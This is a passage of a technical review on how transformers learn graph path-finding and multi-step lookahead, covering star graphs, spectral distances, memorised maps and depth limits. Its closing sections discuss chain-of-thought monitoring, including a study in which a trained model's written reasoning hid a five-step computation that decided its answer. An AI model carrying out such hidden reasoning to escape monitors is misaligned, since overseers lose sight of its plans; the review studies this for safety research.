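| Task or method | Steps covered by k layers | 6 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing one edge per layer | k − 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Testing reachability before a written move | 1 + 2^(k−3) | 9 | 33 |
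| Following a chain of lookups | 2^(k−1) − 1 | 31 | 127 |
| Merging reachable sets, at best | 2^(k−1) | 32 | 128 |
| Deciding connectivity in undirected graphs | 3^k | 729 | 6,561 |

The higher numbers are partly due to easier tasks and more convenient inputs. For instance, Ye and colleagues' model receives a complete list of each node's neighbours, so it doesn't have to assemble the list from separate tokens.

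### Why existing weights may be hard to find

Lower bounds apply to every trained model, because no training method can find weights that solve a task if none exist. Constructions are much weaker evidence about trained models, because their designers know the algorithm and can set all the weights at once. Gradient descent has to build the mechanism from random weights, and a partial mechanism may do no better than guessing, as with the chains of lookups on star graphs.

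Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find part of their construction, but only for two layers and ordinary depth-first search, which involves no lookahead. Training adjusts only the weights that determine where the second layer's two heads attend. Every training example is the same small tree with its nodes renamed, and the model is trained to enter a central node, visit each of its children in turn and then go back.

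Every way of naming the nodes is equally likely, so training treats all nodes alike. Each trained matrix therefore has only two values, one for a node matched with itself and one for two different nodes. There are four matrices, so Ma and Sojoudi only have to track eight numbers. They prove that the scores for moving forward grow faster than those for going back, so the model eventually makes valid moves on every graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the trained model made valid moves in all 64,325 test situations, taken from 300 random graphs.

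The proof also requires initial weights that slightly favour matching nodes. If all the weights start out equal, the backtracking head may never become active. The proof does not address whether gradient descent would find the layers that double the range.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that what a transformer learns can fall far short of what its layers could compute. The model must decide whether two nodes are connected in a graph that is either one cycle of 2n nodes or two cycles of n. A logarithmic number of layers is enough to solve this. But any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so a model that combines fewer than n edges has no information about the answer. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. For a variant with three cycles, Abbe and colleagues prove that, under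 certain assumptions, gradient descent cannot do usefully better than guessing.

Training on easier examples can close this gap. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a chain of k lookups that alternates between tables in the prompt and tables the model must learn. A transformer with about log k layers can compute the answer. But if all training examples have the full length, methods that learn from averages over the data, as gradient descent essentially does, need an amount of data or computation that grows exponentially with k. If the training data also contains chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, gradient descent provably learns the task with an amount that grows only as a power of k. The short chains can come first or be mixed in with the long ones. This result supports Frydenlund's explanation of why star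 graphs became learnable once the training data included shorter searches.

Sanford and colleagues also mixed chain lengths, training transformers to follow up to 16 lookups. Each added layer roughly doubled the length the models could handle, from 4 with four layers to 8 with five and 16 with six. The attention patterns resembled those in their hand-designed construction, so training had found a similar solution.

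## Path finding by learned distances and memorised graphs

A transformer can choose its next node by estimating how far each candidate is from the goal, without following the edges in between as tree climbing and merging reachable sets do. If the estimates are good enough, moving to the candidate with the shortest estimated distance each time leads to the goal. The model may compute the distances from the edge list in the prompt or, if every question is about the same graph, look them up in its weights.

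### Distances computed from the prompt

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to write shortest paths in undirected graphs with 3 to 10 nodes, which could contain cycles. The test graphs had structures that never appeared in training, and the researchers shuffled the edges and renamed the nodes. Two-layer models learned the task, even with a single attention head per layer, but one-layer models did not.

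The shortest path in a 10-node graph can have up to nine edges, which is too many for two layers of climbing or merging but not for the method that Ye and colleagues analysed.

Cohen and colleagues found that the first layer gives each edge a hidden state, and that distances between these states resemble distances from spectral graph theory, which describes graphs by the eigenvectors of matrices. They found no sign of dynamic programming, the standard approach to shortest paths, which builds answers for long routes from answers for shorter ones.

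The relevant matrix belongs to the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and links two of these nodes if the original edges meet. Its Laplacian is

L = D − A

A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and 0 elsewhere, and D has each node's number of links on its diagonal. Cohen and colleagues use a version of L rescaled so that nodes with many links do not dominate. An eigenvector v satisfies Lv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue, and assigns one number to each edge of the original graph. When λ is small, edges that meet tend to get similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, and its eigenvector contains no information about distance. The eigenvector for the next smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector, separates the two most weakly connected parts of the graph. Several eigenvectors together give each edge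 a set of coordinates.

Take a ring of seven nodes:

S–A, A–B, B–G, G–D, D–E, E–F, F–S. Goal: G. Start: S.

The route through A has three edges and the route through F has four. The line graph of a ring is again a ring, and the eigenvectors for its two smallest non-zero eigenvalues place the seven edges at equal intervals on a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the straight-line distances between the edges at S and the edges at G are:

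| | B–G | G–D |
|---|---|---|
| S–A | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| S–F | 1.95 | 1.95 |

S–A is closest to an edge at the goal, so the next node is A. From A, the edge A–B is 0.87 from B–G, while going back along S–A would leave a distance of 1.56, so the next node is B. The edge B–G then touches the goal. Cohen and colleagues call this procedure Spectral Line Navigation. It compares only a few distances for each choice and never lists the nodes of a route.

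### How well the spectral account fits

The second layer of the trained models contains heads that suit this procedure. One attends to edges at the current node and another to edges at the goal. In the four-head model, the first head's average normalised attention was 0.75 on edges at the current node and 0.03 on other edges. The second head's was 0.87 on edges at the goal and 0.04 on other edges.

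Cohen and colleagues compared the hidden states with the eigenvectors by reducing both to a few coordinates per edge and measuring the distances between all pairs of edges. The two sets of distances had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 for models with one, two and four heads, where 1 means identical up to scale, and 0.83 with eight heads.

The account also correctly predicted how many dimensions a model's hidden state needs. A graph with 10 nodes has at most 45 edges, so a hidden state needs about 45 dimensions to represent the full line graph. Models with 64 or more dimensions learned the task, and a model with 32 failed. The smaller model succeeded when the training graphs had at most 15 or 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35. During training, accuracy rose at the same time for all path lengths above two nodes. In the tree experiments, by contrast, networks learned short paths before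 long ones, as one would expect if each further step requires another lookup.

All of this evidence is correlational, because no experiment changed an edge's hidden state to see whether the model then chose a different node. The similarity scores come from averages over 100 shuffled copies of each graph. In any one prompt, an edge's token cannot receive information from edges listed after it, so its coordinates must be less accurate than the averages suggest. It is also unclear how a single layer would compute coordinates that depend on the whole graph.

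The transformer scored 99.42 per cent and the extracted procedure 99.32 per cent, but these figures are less informative than they look because any correct method would score close to 100. Two methods with nearly the same score may also fail on different graphs. The procedure also had the advantage of using a different number of eigenvectors for different graphs. The Fiedler vector alone was enough for about 80 per cent of them, and Cohen and colleagues used more eigenvectors for the others. A version that used the same number of eigenvectors for every graph might do worse.

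### A graph stored in the weights

In the other experiments of this kind, every example comes from one fixed graph. The prompt gives a start and a goal but no edges, so the model has to learn the graph from the paths in its training data.

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained models to write paths through a directed graph and then reduced the model to a single attention layer. Its attention went almost entirely to the goal and the current node. They could imitate it with a simple rule that gives each candidate k the score

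score(k) = (v_goal + v_current) · e_k

The v's are vectors that the attention layer computes from the two nodes, and e_k is the model's vector for the candidate. The dot is the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The rule found a valid path for 99.8 per cent of 500 pairs not in the training data, compared with 99.6 per cent for the model. More than 75 per cent of their paths were identical.

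The term for the current node favours its neighbours. The term for the goal falls as the candidate's distance from the goal grows, so the stored vectors contain approximate distances. This also explains why the models preferred short paths. But the distances were not accurate enough to replace writing out the path. The models did worse when they had to state directly whether one node could reach another than when they wrote the path first, especially if the training paths were short.

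### Why a model may fail to join two observations

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, reached a less favourable conclusion with nearly the same formula. In their analysis, the score of a candidate is the sum of two table entries:

score(k) = M(current, k) + V(goal, k)

Table M records which nodes are adjacent, and table V records which nodes can reach each goal. If both tables are complete, choosing a next node that scores high in both always gives a valid path. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one head can store both tables if its vectors have about as many dimensions as the graph has nodes. But training fills in V only partly, because it marks a node as able to reach a goal only if that node appeared after the start of some training path to that goal.

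Here is the seven-node graph again, with start S and goal G:

S→A, S→B, A→C, A→D, C→D, B→E, E→G

Suppose that the training data for this part of the graph consist of the paths S→A, S→B→E and B→E→G. A person could join the last two and conclude that S reaches G through B. With a 1 for everything the model has observed and a 0 for everything else, the scores at S are:

| Candidate | Followed S in training | Appeared after the start of a path to G | Score |
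|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B does not stand out, because the only training path from B to G begins at B. The model may go to A, or jump to E or G along an edge that doesn't exist. In a larger graph, one training path that passed through B on its way to G would have given B a score of 2.

Wang and colleagues explain this gap by following the gradients in a simplified one-layer model. If k never comes next on the training paths to a goal, every training step that involves this goal lowers V(goal, k). If k sometimes comes next, the gradient pushes the entry back up whenever it gets too low. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. V(G, B) adds to B's score whatever the current node is, so raising it to make the correct inference would increase the loss, because the model would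 then predict B on training paths to G where B never came next.

Full transformers behaved much as the analysis predicts. Wang and colleagues trained them on graphs with 100 to 500 nodes. In the one-layer, one-head models whose weights they examined, connected pairs of nodes scored about the same as unconnected pairs if the training data had not shown the connection. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* that accuracy was over 90 per cent when the training data showed that the start or one of its neighbours could reach the goal, but about 60 per cent when the model had to combine observations across one more step. Going from one layer to six improved accuracy slightly at most, although more layers should have helped a model that searched. It mattered more that the hidden states were large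 enough for the number of nodes.

Zhong and colleagues added multi-token prediction, so that the model also had to predict the node after next. If the data contain another path to G, such as X→Y→E→G, the model now has to predict E as well as Y when it is at X. If it has learned elsewhere that B leads to E, training on this prediction raises V(G, B), and the model learns that B can reach G. The same update strengthens a false edge from X to B, but in their experiments the gain outweighed this error.

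The models that Khona and colleagues trained did combine pieces of different training paths, even without such a change. Nobody has settled why the results differ. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* suggests that it may matter whether models also memorise the edges separately, as that paper's models do, or learn only from whole paths, as those in ALPINE did.

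### Star graphs become easy once memorised

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Shahriar Noroozizadeh, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues gave this kind of memory a much harder test. Next-token training usually fails on star graphs when the prompt lists the edges, but here the model had to memorise the edges of one very large star. One such star had 10,000 arms and about 50,000 nodes. The model saw every edge in both directions, and for 75 per cent of the arms it was also trained to write the path from the centre to the last node. In the test, it was given the last node of one of the other arms and had to write the path.

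Transformers with 12 layers found the right path with up to 100 per cent accuracy, whereas guessing would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. They also succeeded when the first node was the only path-finding target in training. Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument implies that learning the chain of backward lookups from this target alone should be extremely hard.

The explanation that Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose is that the model doesn't need the chain. They distinguish two ways to store a graph. In associative memory, each node has an arbitrary vector, and a separate matrix W records the edges:

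score(u, v) = e_u · W e_v

This score is high only for neighbours, so finding a node five edges away takes five lookups. In geometric memory, the node vectors themselves reflect the shape of the graph:

score(u, v) = e_u · e_v

Nodes several edges apart can then have a high score even if they never appeared together in training. Suppose the last node of an arm has the vector (0.9, 0.2), and two neighbours of the centre have the vectors (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The inner products are 0.74 and 0.27, so the first neighbour is on the same arm as the last node. This comparison takes one step, however long the arm is.

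In the trained models, the vectors for the first and last nodes of an arm were closer to each other than to those of other arms. This also held for models that had memorised only the edges and never practised finding paths. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained such a model to name the first node, it briefly reached high accuracy on arms it had not practised. When they froze the node vectors at their random starting values, the model failed even after 50,000 passes through the data. This suggests that the model needs structured vectors, although Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The models also did not learn the nodes near the goal first, which counts against a backward chain.

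Part of the explanation for the long-range information is again spectral. The entries of A^ℓ count the walks of ℓ steps between two nodes. A^ℓ has the same eigenvectors as A, with each eigenvalue raised to the power ℓ. If two eigenvalues of A are 2 and 1, they become 32 and 1 in A⁵, so the first eigenvector accounts for most of the structure at a distance of five steps. Vectors that emphasise the leading eigenvectors therefore contain information about distant nodes but less local detail. In very small networks, the learned vectors matched these eigenvectors closely. The vectors learned by transformers matched them less closely, perhaps because transformers also store some edges associatively.

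Why training produces this form of memory rather than another is an open question. On small graphs, a network with frozen node vectors can store all the edges in two training steps, while the geometric arrangement takes about a hundred. The geometric arrangement also doesn't save space on a star graph.

Training on edges in only one direction was not enough for the method to succeed on the large stars. When every node along the arms also branched, accuracy was above chance but well below that on plain stars, especially when the test questions concerned branches on which the model had practised no paths. It is not known how well the method works on less regular graphs.

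### A causal test on the streets of Manhattan

The evidence that a model uses stored geometry is stronger for a larger network trained on a real street map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, with turns given as compass directions. They tested the models on detours by sometimes replacing a model's move with the legal move it ranked lowest. A model trained on shortest routes succeeded on 99 per cent of trips without detours, 66 per cent when each move had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, and 6 per cent when that chance was 10 per cent. A model trained on random walks did much better, succeeding on 93 per cent of trips when the chance was 50 per cent and 51 per cent when it was 75 per cent.

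Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned a coherent map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model trained on random walks and found a largely correct map. When they inserted the internal representation of an intersection and gave the model a move, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6 per cent of streets.

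The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a part of its hidden state that encodes the direction from the current intersection to the destination. The compass raises the scores of legal moves in that direction. When they set it to a direction of their choice, the taxi went that way for the next 12 moves. When they removed it, the moves remained legal but the taxi seldom reached distant destinations. These interventions show that the model uses this direction to choose moves, but not that it works out a route. On a street grid, a taxi can often reach its destination just by heading towards it.

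Many failures occurred because the model represented its current location poorly. Repeated detours left the taxi far from its goal late in a long trip, which almost never happened in training. The signal for the current intersection weakened, and the model confused that intersection with others. Strengthening the signal made more of the moves legal. Failure under detours is therefore weak evidence about the model's map. Handling detours successfully doesn't prove that the model searches, because it could look up stored directions from its new location.

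### Whether stored distances count as lookahead

Chess programs often use endgame tables that list the best result for every position with a few pieces. A program with such a table can play the first move of a forced win dozens of moves long without examining any of those moves, because it looks up a result that someone has already computed.

The same is largely true of a transformer that has memorised distances. Its choice of next step depends on where the later steps lead, but it learned this during training, so the choice doesn't count as lookahead. The length of the path therefore doesn't indicate the model's planning horizon.

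The model can also combine the two methods, storing some connections and following others. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer faces a trade-off between its number of layers and its storage capacity when it answers questions that link several memorised facts, unless it writes out the intermediate steps.

The shortest-path models of Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, receive a new graph each time, so they have to compute the distances after reading the prompt. These distances depend on edges well beyond the next node. If the spectral account is right, the model looks ahead by working out how close each choice brings it to the goal. It doesn't search in the usual way, because it never follows a possible route, and it makes little sense to count how many steps ahead it looks.

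### How to tell a distance from a search

A model that has memorised one graph would fail on a new one even if it searched its stored edges, so closing an edge of the familiar graph is a fairer test of whether it searches. Suppose the model has memorised the seven-node ring and the prompt states that B–G is closed. The only route from S to G now goes through F. A model that relies on stored distances still chooses A, which was two edges from G before the closure, while a model that follows edges can find that the way is blocked. The model would need training on questions with closed edges, or it might fail only because it hasn't learned what the notice means. The test should then close edges that were always open in training. It should also include closures that don't affect the best route, such as D–E, to check that the model hasn't just learned to change direction whenever any edge is closed.

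A model that passes has recomputed something from the prompt, which it could have done by searching or by updating its distances. Interventions on hidden states can distinguish the two. If the model searches, patching an intermediate node such as B should change the first step. If it compares distances, moving the hidden state of S–F closer to that of B–G should make it choose F, even though no edge has changed.

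Mistakes can also help show whether a model uses spectral distances or searches. On some graphs, the edge that is closest by spectral distance does not lie on a shortest path. A model that uses these distances should choose the same wrong node as the spectral procedure on such graphs, however short the path is. A model that searches should choose correctly if it has enough layers for the path's length.

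## How many steps ahead language models learn to look on star graphs

A model can't rely on stored distances on a graph it has never seen. On a new star graph, arm length determines how many steps the model must look ahead. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Yi Xu, Philipp Jettkant and Laura Ruis used this to measure how far ahead models learn to look without being shown the intermediate steps. They tested models ranging from a transformer with 1.6 million parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

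### One answer and one arm length

The prompts have the usual form, with shuffled edges followed by the start and the goal, but the model outputs only the first node on the path, so it must do all of its lookahead in a single forward pass. Training never reveals part of the path, which rules out the Clever Hans cheat. Xu and colleagues turned off the hidden reasoning that GPT-5.4 can do before it answers.

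Each training run used graphs of one size, with m edges in every arm, so the training data included no shorter arms. The researchers began with m = 3. If a model learned this length, they restarted from the original untrained or pretrained model and trained it with m = 4, and so on. At each length they tried graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms.

The five-armed graph used earlier to explain star graphs, with the path 40, 29, 50, 34, has m = 3. Working backward from 34 takes two lookups, one to find 50 and one to find 29. In general, working backward takes m − 1 lookups. If the arm ended at 50, m would be 2 and the answer would be the only node connected to the goal. An induction head can find that node, so Xu and colleagues treat m = 2 as requiring no lookahead and leave it out.

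Guessing is right half the time with two arms but only a tenth of the time with ten. To compare them, the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score, where k is the number of arms:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. An accuracy of 70 per cent gives a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. A model counts as able to look m steps ahead if, for at least one number of arms, guessing would match its accuracy less than once in 100,000 attempts. On 100 test graphs, this requires at least 72 right answers with two arms or 26 with ten, so a model can pass while getting most ten-armed graphs wrong.

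### More arms are easier to master than longer ones

The table shows the number of arm counts, out of five, on which each trained model beat guessing. A dash means the researchers had already stopped at a shorter length.

| Model | Training graphs | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
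| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The Qwen models are open-weight language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The longest arm that a model could learn grew from three edges for the small transformer to five for GPT-4o. There were almost no partial successes, since every model that beat guessing had a skill of at least 0.96 and the rest scored no higher than 0.08.

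Larger models handled additional arms much better. Qwen 2.5-7B perfectly solved graphs with ten arms of three edges, on which the small transformer failed, but both models failed completely when the arms had four edges. Graph size doesn't explain the failure on longer arms, because GPT-4o learned graphs with ten arms of three edges (31 nodes) but not graphs with two arms of six edges (13 nodes).

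Making the small transformer bigger did not help. Xu and colleagues tried 16 and 32 layers instead of 8, up to 8 attention heads instead of 1, and hidden states up to four times as wide. All the larger networks failed at four edges, and those with 8 heads or the widest hidden states also failed on five-armed graphs that the original network had solved. Eight layers are enough in theory, because a network that climbs just one edge per layer would still cover seven edges.

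GPT-5.4 is not available for fine-tuning, so the researchers tested it by prompting. Without examples, it beat guessing at up to five steps of lookahead. With three solved graphs of the same size in the prompt, it reached seven steps and failed at eight. Its average skill with examples was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six.

The figure of five steps without examples is probably too low. On six-step graphs, GPT-5.4's skill was between 0.10 and 0.23 for every number of arms. Its score with ten arms corresponds to 25 right answers out of 100, one short of the threshold. Guessing would be very unlikely to produce all five results, so the model must have looked six steps ahead on at least some of these graphs.

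### Learning in two stages

The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which raised its accuracy on new graphs to 1/k. It then either found the whole chain, and accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent, or began to memorise, and the loss on the training graphs kept falling while the loss on new graphs rose.

With ten arms, the network did not even learn to name a neighbour reliably, so its skill was below zero. With longer arms, it learned to do so, but its skill stayed at zero. The language models always completed the first stage and failed only in the second. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model's capacity limits breadth, while depth depends on whether training discovers the strategy.

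The sudden jump agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that a chain of lookups doesn't help a model until every lookup is correct. Some of the results also look like luck. GPT-4o learned five-edge arms on graphs with 2, 3, 5 and 10 arms but guessed on graphs with 4, and Qwen 3-8B learned four-edge arms with every number of arms except 2. If difficulty rose smoothly with the number of arms, the results would not be this irregular.

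### Signs that the models work backward

To see how the small transformer solves the task, Xu and colleagues measured what share of its attention from the last prompt position to edges fell on the correct arm, summed over all layers. If attention is spread evenly over k arms, this share is 1/k. On four-edge arms, where the network failed, the shares were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, almost exactly 1/k. The shares were well above 1/k on the three-edge graphs with three to five arms that it had learned. On graphs with four or five arms, the early layers attended to the goal and later ones to edges closer and closer to the start.

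This pattern resembles the climb in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network, but the evidence is weaker because nobody swapped hidden states to see whether the answer changed. The measure also covers only the last position, so it would miss reachable sets that the network merges elsewhere. On two-armed graphs, the share stayed at 0.50 even though the network solved them. The researchers suggest that the network follows one arm at random and picks the other if the goal isn't on the first.

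The evidence for the language models comes from their mistakes on arms longer than those in training. Suppose a model has learned to make up to two lookups, and the example path now has an extra node: 40, 29, 50, 34, 71. Two lookups from 71 lead to 50, which is on the right arm but isn't next to the start. This kind of mistake made up 95 per cent of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. Models that had learned only to guess never made it.

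Naming a node halfway along the correct arm suggests that the model chained backward and stopped too early. A model that searched forward from the start and ran out of layers would more likely name the wrong neighbour. This error also explains why some models scored below chance on long arms, since a random guess among the neighbours is sometimes right. Larger models made a smaller share of these errors. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models learn several strategies at once, but they did not test this.

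### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

Models that had learned one arm length could often handle longer arms without more training. Xu and colleagues took the version of each language model that had mastered its hardest graphs and tested it on arms of 3 to 10 edges. All did nearly perfectly on shorter arms, and all except Qwen 2.5-7B also beat chance on arms one edge longer than those they had trained on. Qwen 3-32B, trained on five-edge arms, stayed above chance up to eight edges. The paper gives eight steps as the overall limit, although its description of GPT-4o's results implies nine. Performance fell steadily with each added edge.

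Models trained on five-edge arms sometimes handled arms of eight edges, yet models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight edges never did better than guessing. A model could thus carry out a strategy on graphs that could not have taught it that strategy. This result is the main reason to separate discovering a strategy from executing it. The success on eight-edge arms also implies that the model's layers can hold more than five steps.

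In a control experiment, the researchers trained models to write out the backward path before answering, so the models did not have to discover this strategy themselves. In the example, the target became 34, 50, 29. With the path written out, a model needs only one lookup per forward pass. Every language model learned this within about 20 training updates and had an average skill of at least 0.99 on arms of 20 edges, the longest tested. The small transformer usually learned it too but failed on some graphs with many arms, including those with ten arms of 20 edges.

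The small transformer could also learn to do some of the written steps within its layers. Implicit chain of thought (ICoT) starts training with the complete written path and removes its nodes one at a time until only the answer is left. On two-armed graphs, the network trained this way looked up to six steps ahead with nearly perfect accuracy, twice as far as when it was trained on answers alone. At seven steps, it got every graph wrong. ICoT did not help on graphs with three or more arms, where the network never got past three steps.

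### Why earlier studies disagreed

Bachmann and Nagarajan's transformers never learned to look ahead on star graphs, while Saparov and colleagues' transformers looked up to 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues, like Frydenlund, point to the easier graphs in mixed training data as the reason, because a model can use them to learn the chain of steps gradually. If all the arms have the same length, the model has to learn the whole chain at once, and in these experiments models managed that only when the arms were short.

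This also suggests why earlier experiments found no success. Frydenlund's networks did no better than guessing even on graphs of nine nodes. A nine-node graph with two arms has four edges per arm, one more than Xu and colleagues' small transformer could learn.

The comparison with Saparov and colleagues is a confounded test of this explanation, because their networks were trained on 883 million examples instead of 100,000 and could attend in both directions. Frydenlund's results are better evidence, because one-way networks that had done no better than guessing learned the task once some of the training questions needed fewer lookups.

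### Teaching each step in the hidden states

Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the star-graph experiment in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* and added a training signal for the intermediate steps. They count lookups, so their figures are one lower than the ones here, which count edges per arm.

They first trained two small Qwen 3 models on the answer alone, using graphs with five arms. The model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to solve graphs with arms of up to three edges, and the one with 4 billion learned to solve graphs with arms of up to four. Both did so within the first 250 training steps. On longer arms, their accuracy was still at chance after 20,000 steps, or 640,000 training examples. Xu and colleagues' Qwen 3-8B also reached four edges, and these models were trained on 64 times as many examples. A shortage of data therefore probably doesn't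 explain the limit for models of this size.

Ashuach and colleagues then appended one dot to the prompt for each lookup. During training, a small linear classifier predicted the node found by each lookup from the last layer's hidden state at the corresponding dot. In the example, the correct predictions would be 50 at one dot and 29 at the next. The total loss was the loss on the answer plus the classifier's average loss over all lookups. The classifier's predictions are not fed back into the model, and the researchers removed the classifier after training.

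With the same number of training steps, the smaller model now learned arms of 19 edges, the most that five arms and 100 node names allow, and the larger one learned arms of 16. The models trained only on answers received the same dots, so the extra positions don't explain the difference. Six simple rules for guessing the answer from node names or the order of the edges all scored at chance.

In longer runs with three arms, the researchers added the lookups to the classifier's task gradually. These are the longest arms that each model learned:

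| Model | Edges per arm | Accuracy of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15 | 99.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 25 | 95% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32 | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32 | 100% |

Qwen3-1.7B makes 30 lookups with 28 layers, so some layers must cover more than one edge. Merging reachable sets would allow this.

The results confirm that the models can execute far more steps than they discover from answers alone. They also show that eight steps is not a general limit on execution, since these models handled arms four times as long despite being much smaller than GPT-4o. But the method requires someone who already knows every intermediate step. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether such computation develops without this supervision.

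### How firm the ceiling is

*The Depth Ceiling* trained larger models on fewer graphs, which makes the effect of size hard to judge. GPT-4o received only 100 graphs because of the cost, and Qwen 3-32B received 2,000. Both still learned longer arms than smaller models trained on many times more data, and they might have learned even longer ones with as much data. Xu and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the models fell from nearly perfect accuracy to chance when the arms grew by one edge, and because more data had not helped the open models. Results from Ashuach and colleagues support this view for small language models, but nobody has run the same check on GPT-4o.

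Xu and colleagues treat GPT-5.4's seven steps, measured by prompting, as a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve. GPT-4o and Qwen 3-32B reached four steps when prompted with examples and five when fine-tuned, so a fine-tuned GPT-5.4 might well get past seven. Prompting also probably doesn't measure discovery, because GPT-5.4 learned whatever strategy it uses during its original training, which was not restricted to problems of one length. Its seven steps are better compared with the eight that other models could execute than with the five they could discover.

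Training only on the answer also differs from ordinary pretraining, which computes the loss on every token of a text and so would include a star graph's edge list. Trainin and colleagues' left-to-right transformers learned star graphs only when the loss included that list. A limit on lookahead measured with one kind of loss may therefore not apply to another.

Xu and colleagues defend star graphs as the cleanest test available because nothing near the start reveals the answer. They concede that proofs and programs often contain local clues that could make a strategy easier to discover. Collections of real problems also usually include easy ones to train on.

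Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that hidden states at the start of a written chain of thought were usually poor predictors of how long the reasoning would be. They predicted its length well on two tasks, but in both the prompt's length determines the reasoning's length. They predicted it poorly when it depended on the path between two nodes of a graph. This is consistent with models planning little before they start writing, although a model might solve a problem step by step without knowing in advance how many steps it will take.

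### Newer models reason further without writing

Models released since *The Depth Ceiling* appeared in April 2026 can do considerably more in a single pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave models competition mathematics problems and allowed no written reasoning. The institute estimated that GPT-6 Astra solves half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

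Minutes of human work can't be converted into steps of lookahead. A problem may take a person a long time because it involves a lot of arithmetic that a model can do in parallel, or because it requires a fact the model has memorized. The times may also be inaccurate. When Redwood Research measured a time horizon of this kind in December 2025, it used completion times estimated by another language model.

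*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a result closer to the star-graph task. Without reasoning tokens, Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions requiring chains of up to ten lookups. On a star graph, ten backward lookups would correspond to arms of 11 edges. The comparison is approximate because the questions were not star graphs and Astra's training may have included similar questions. Still, the result suggests that seven or eight steps may be too low an estimate for the best current models.

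In the same tests, Astra's results without written reasoning varied widely by task. It solved 78 per cent of chess puzzles and 70 per cent of problems from the Tower of London, a planning puzzle, but only 31 per cent of Sudokus. The post's overall estimate is 15 to 40 minutes of human work. This estimate includes ten imaginary sets of longer tasks on which the researchers assumed Astra would score zero. They added these sets because Astra had already solved nearly everything in ten of the real ones. Without the imaginary tasks, the estimate for short answers was 2.5 hours.

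Astra's design may contribute to its performance. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that this is like adding layers. If a four-layer network runs its two middle layers three times, the input passes through eight layers. According to the post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

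More depth lets a model execute longer chains, but extra layers did not help the small transformer learn them. Repeated layers might help, because they share weights and the network would have to learn the lookup only once. It is not known whether this is why Astra improved. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said Astra is harder to monitor because of its intelligence, not because of changes in architecture.

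### What the results mean for monitoring written reasoning

Companies monitor chains of thought for signs that a model intends to do something harmful. This works best if the model can't do the necessary reasoning without writing it down. Xu and colleagues argue that if similar limits exist on other tasks, a model will have to write out any plan with many dependent steps, unless someone has taught it to carry out such plans internally. They see this as a reason to keep relying on monitoring. In an appendix they go further, saying their work confirms a fundamental need for written reasoning on complex tasks.

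The experiments support the conditional claim much better than the one in the appendix. They show that models rarely discover long chains from final answers when every problem has the same length, but they leave open whether models can execute such chains. Commercial models are also trained on problems of many lengths and on written solutions. Ashuach and colleagues trained a model whose written reasoning gave no sign of a five-step computation that decided its answer. Because they had to supervise the steps of that computation, their result shows that a monitor can miss hidden reasoning, but not that ordinary training produces it.

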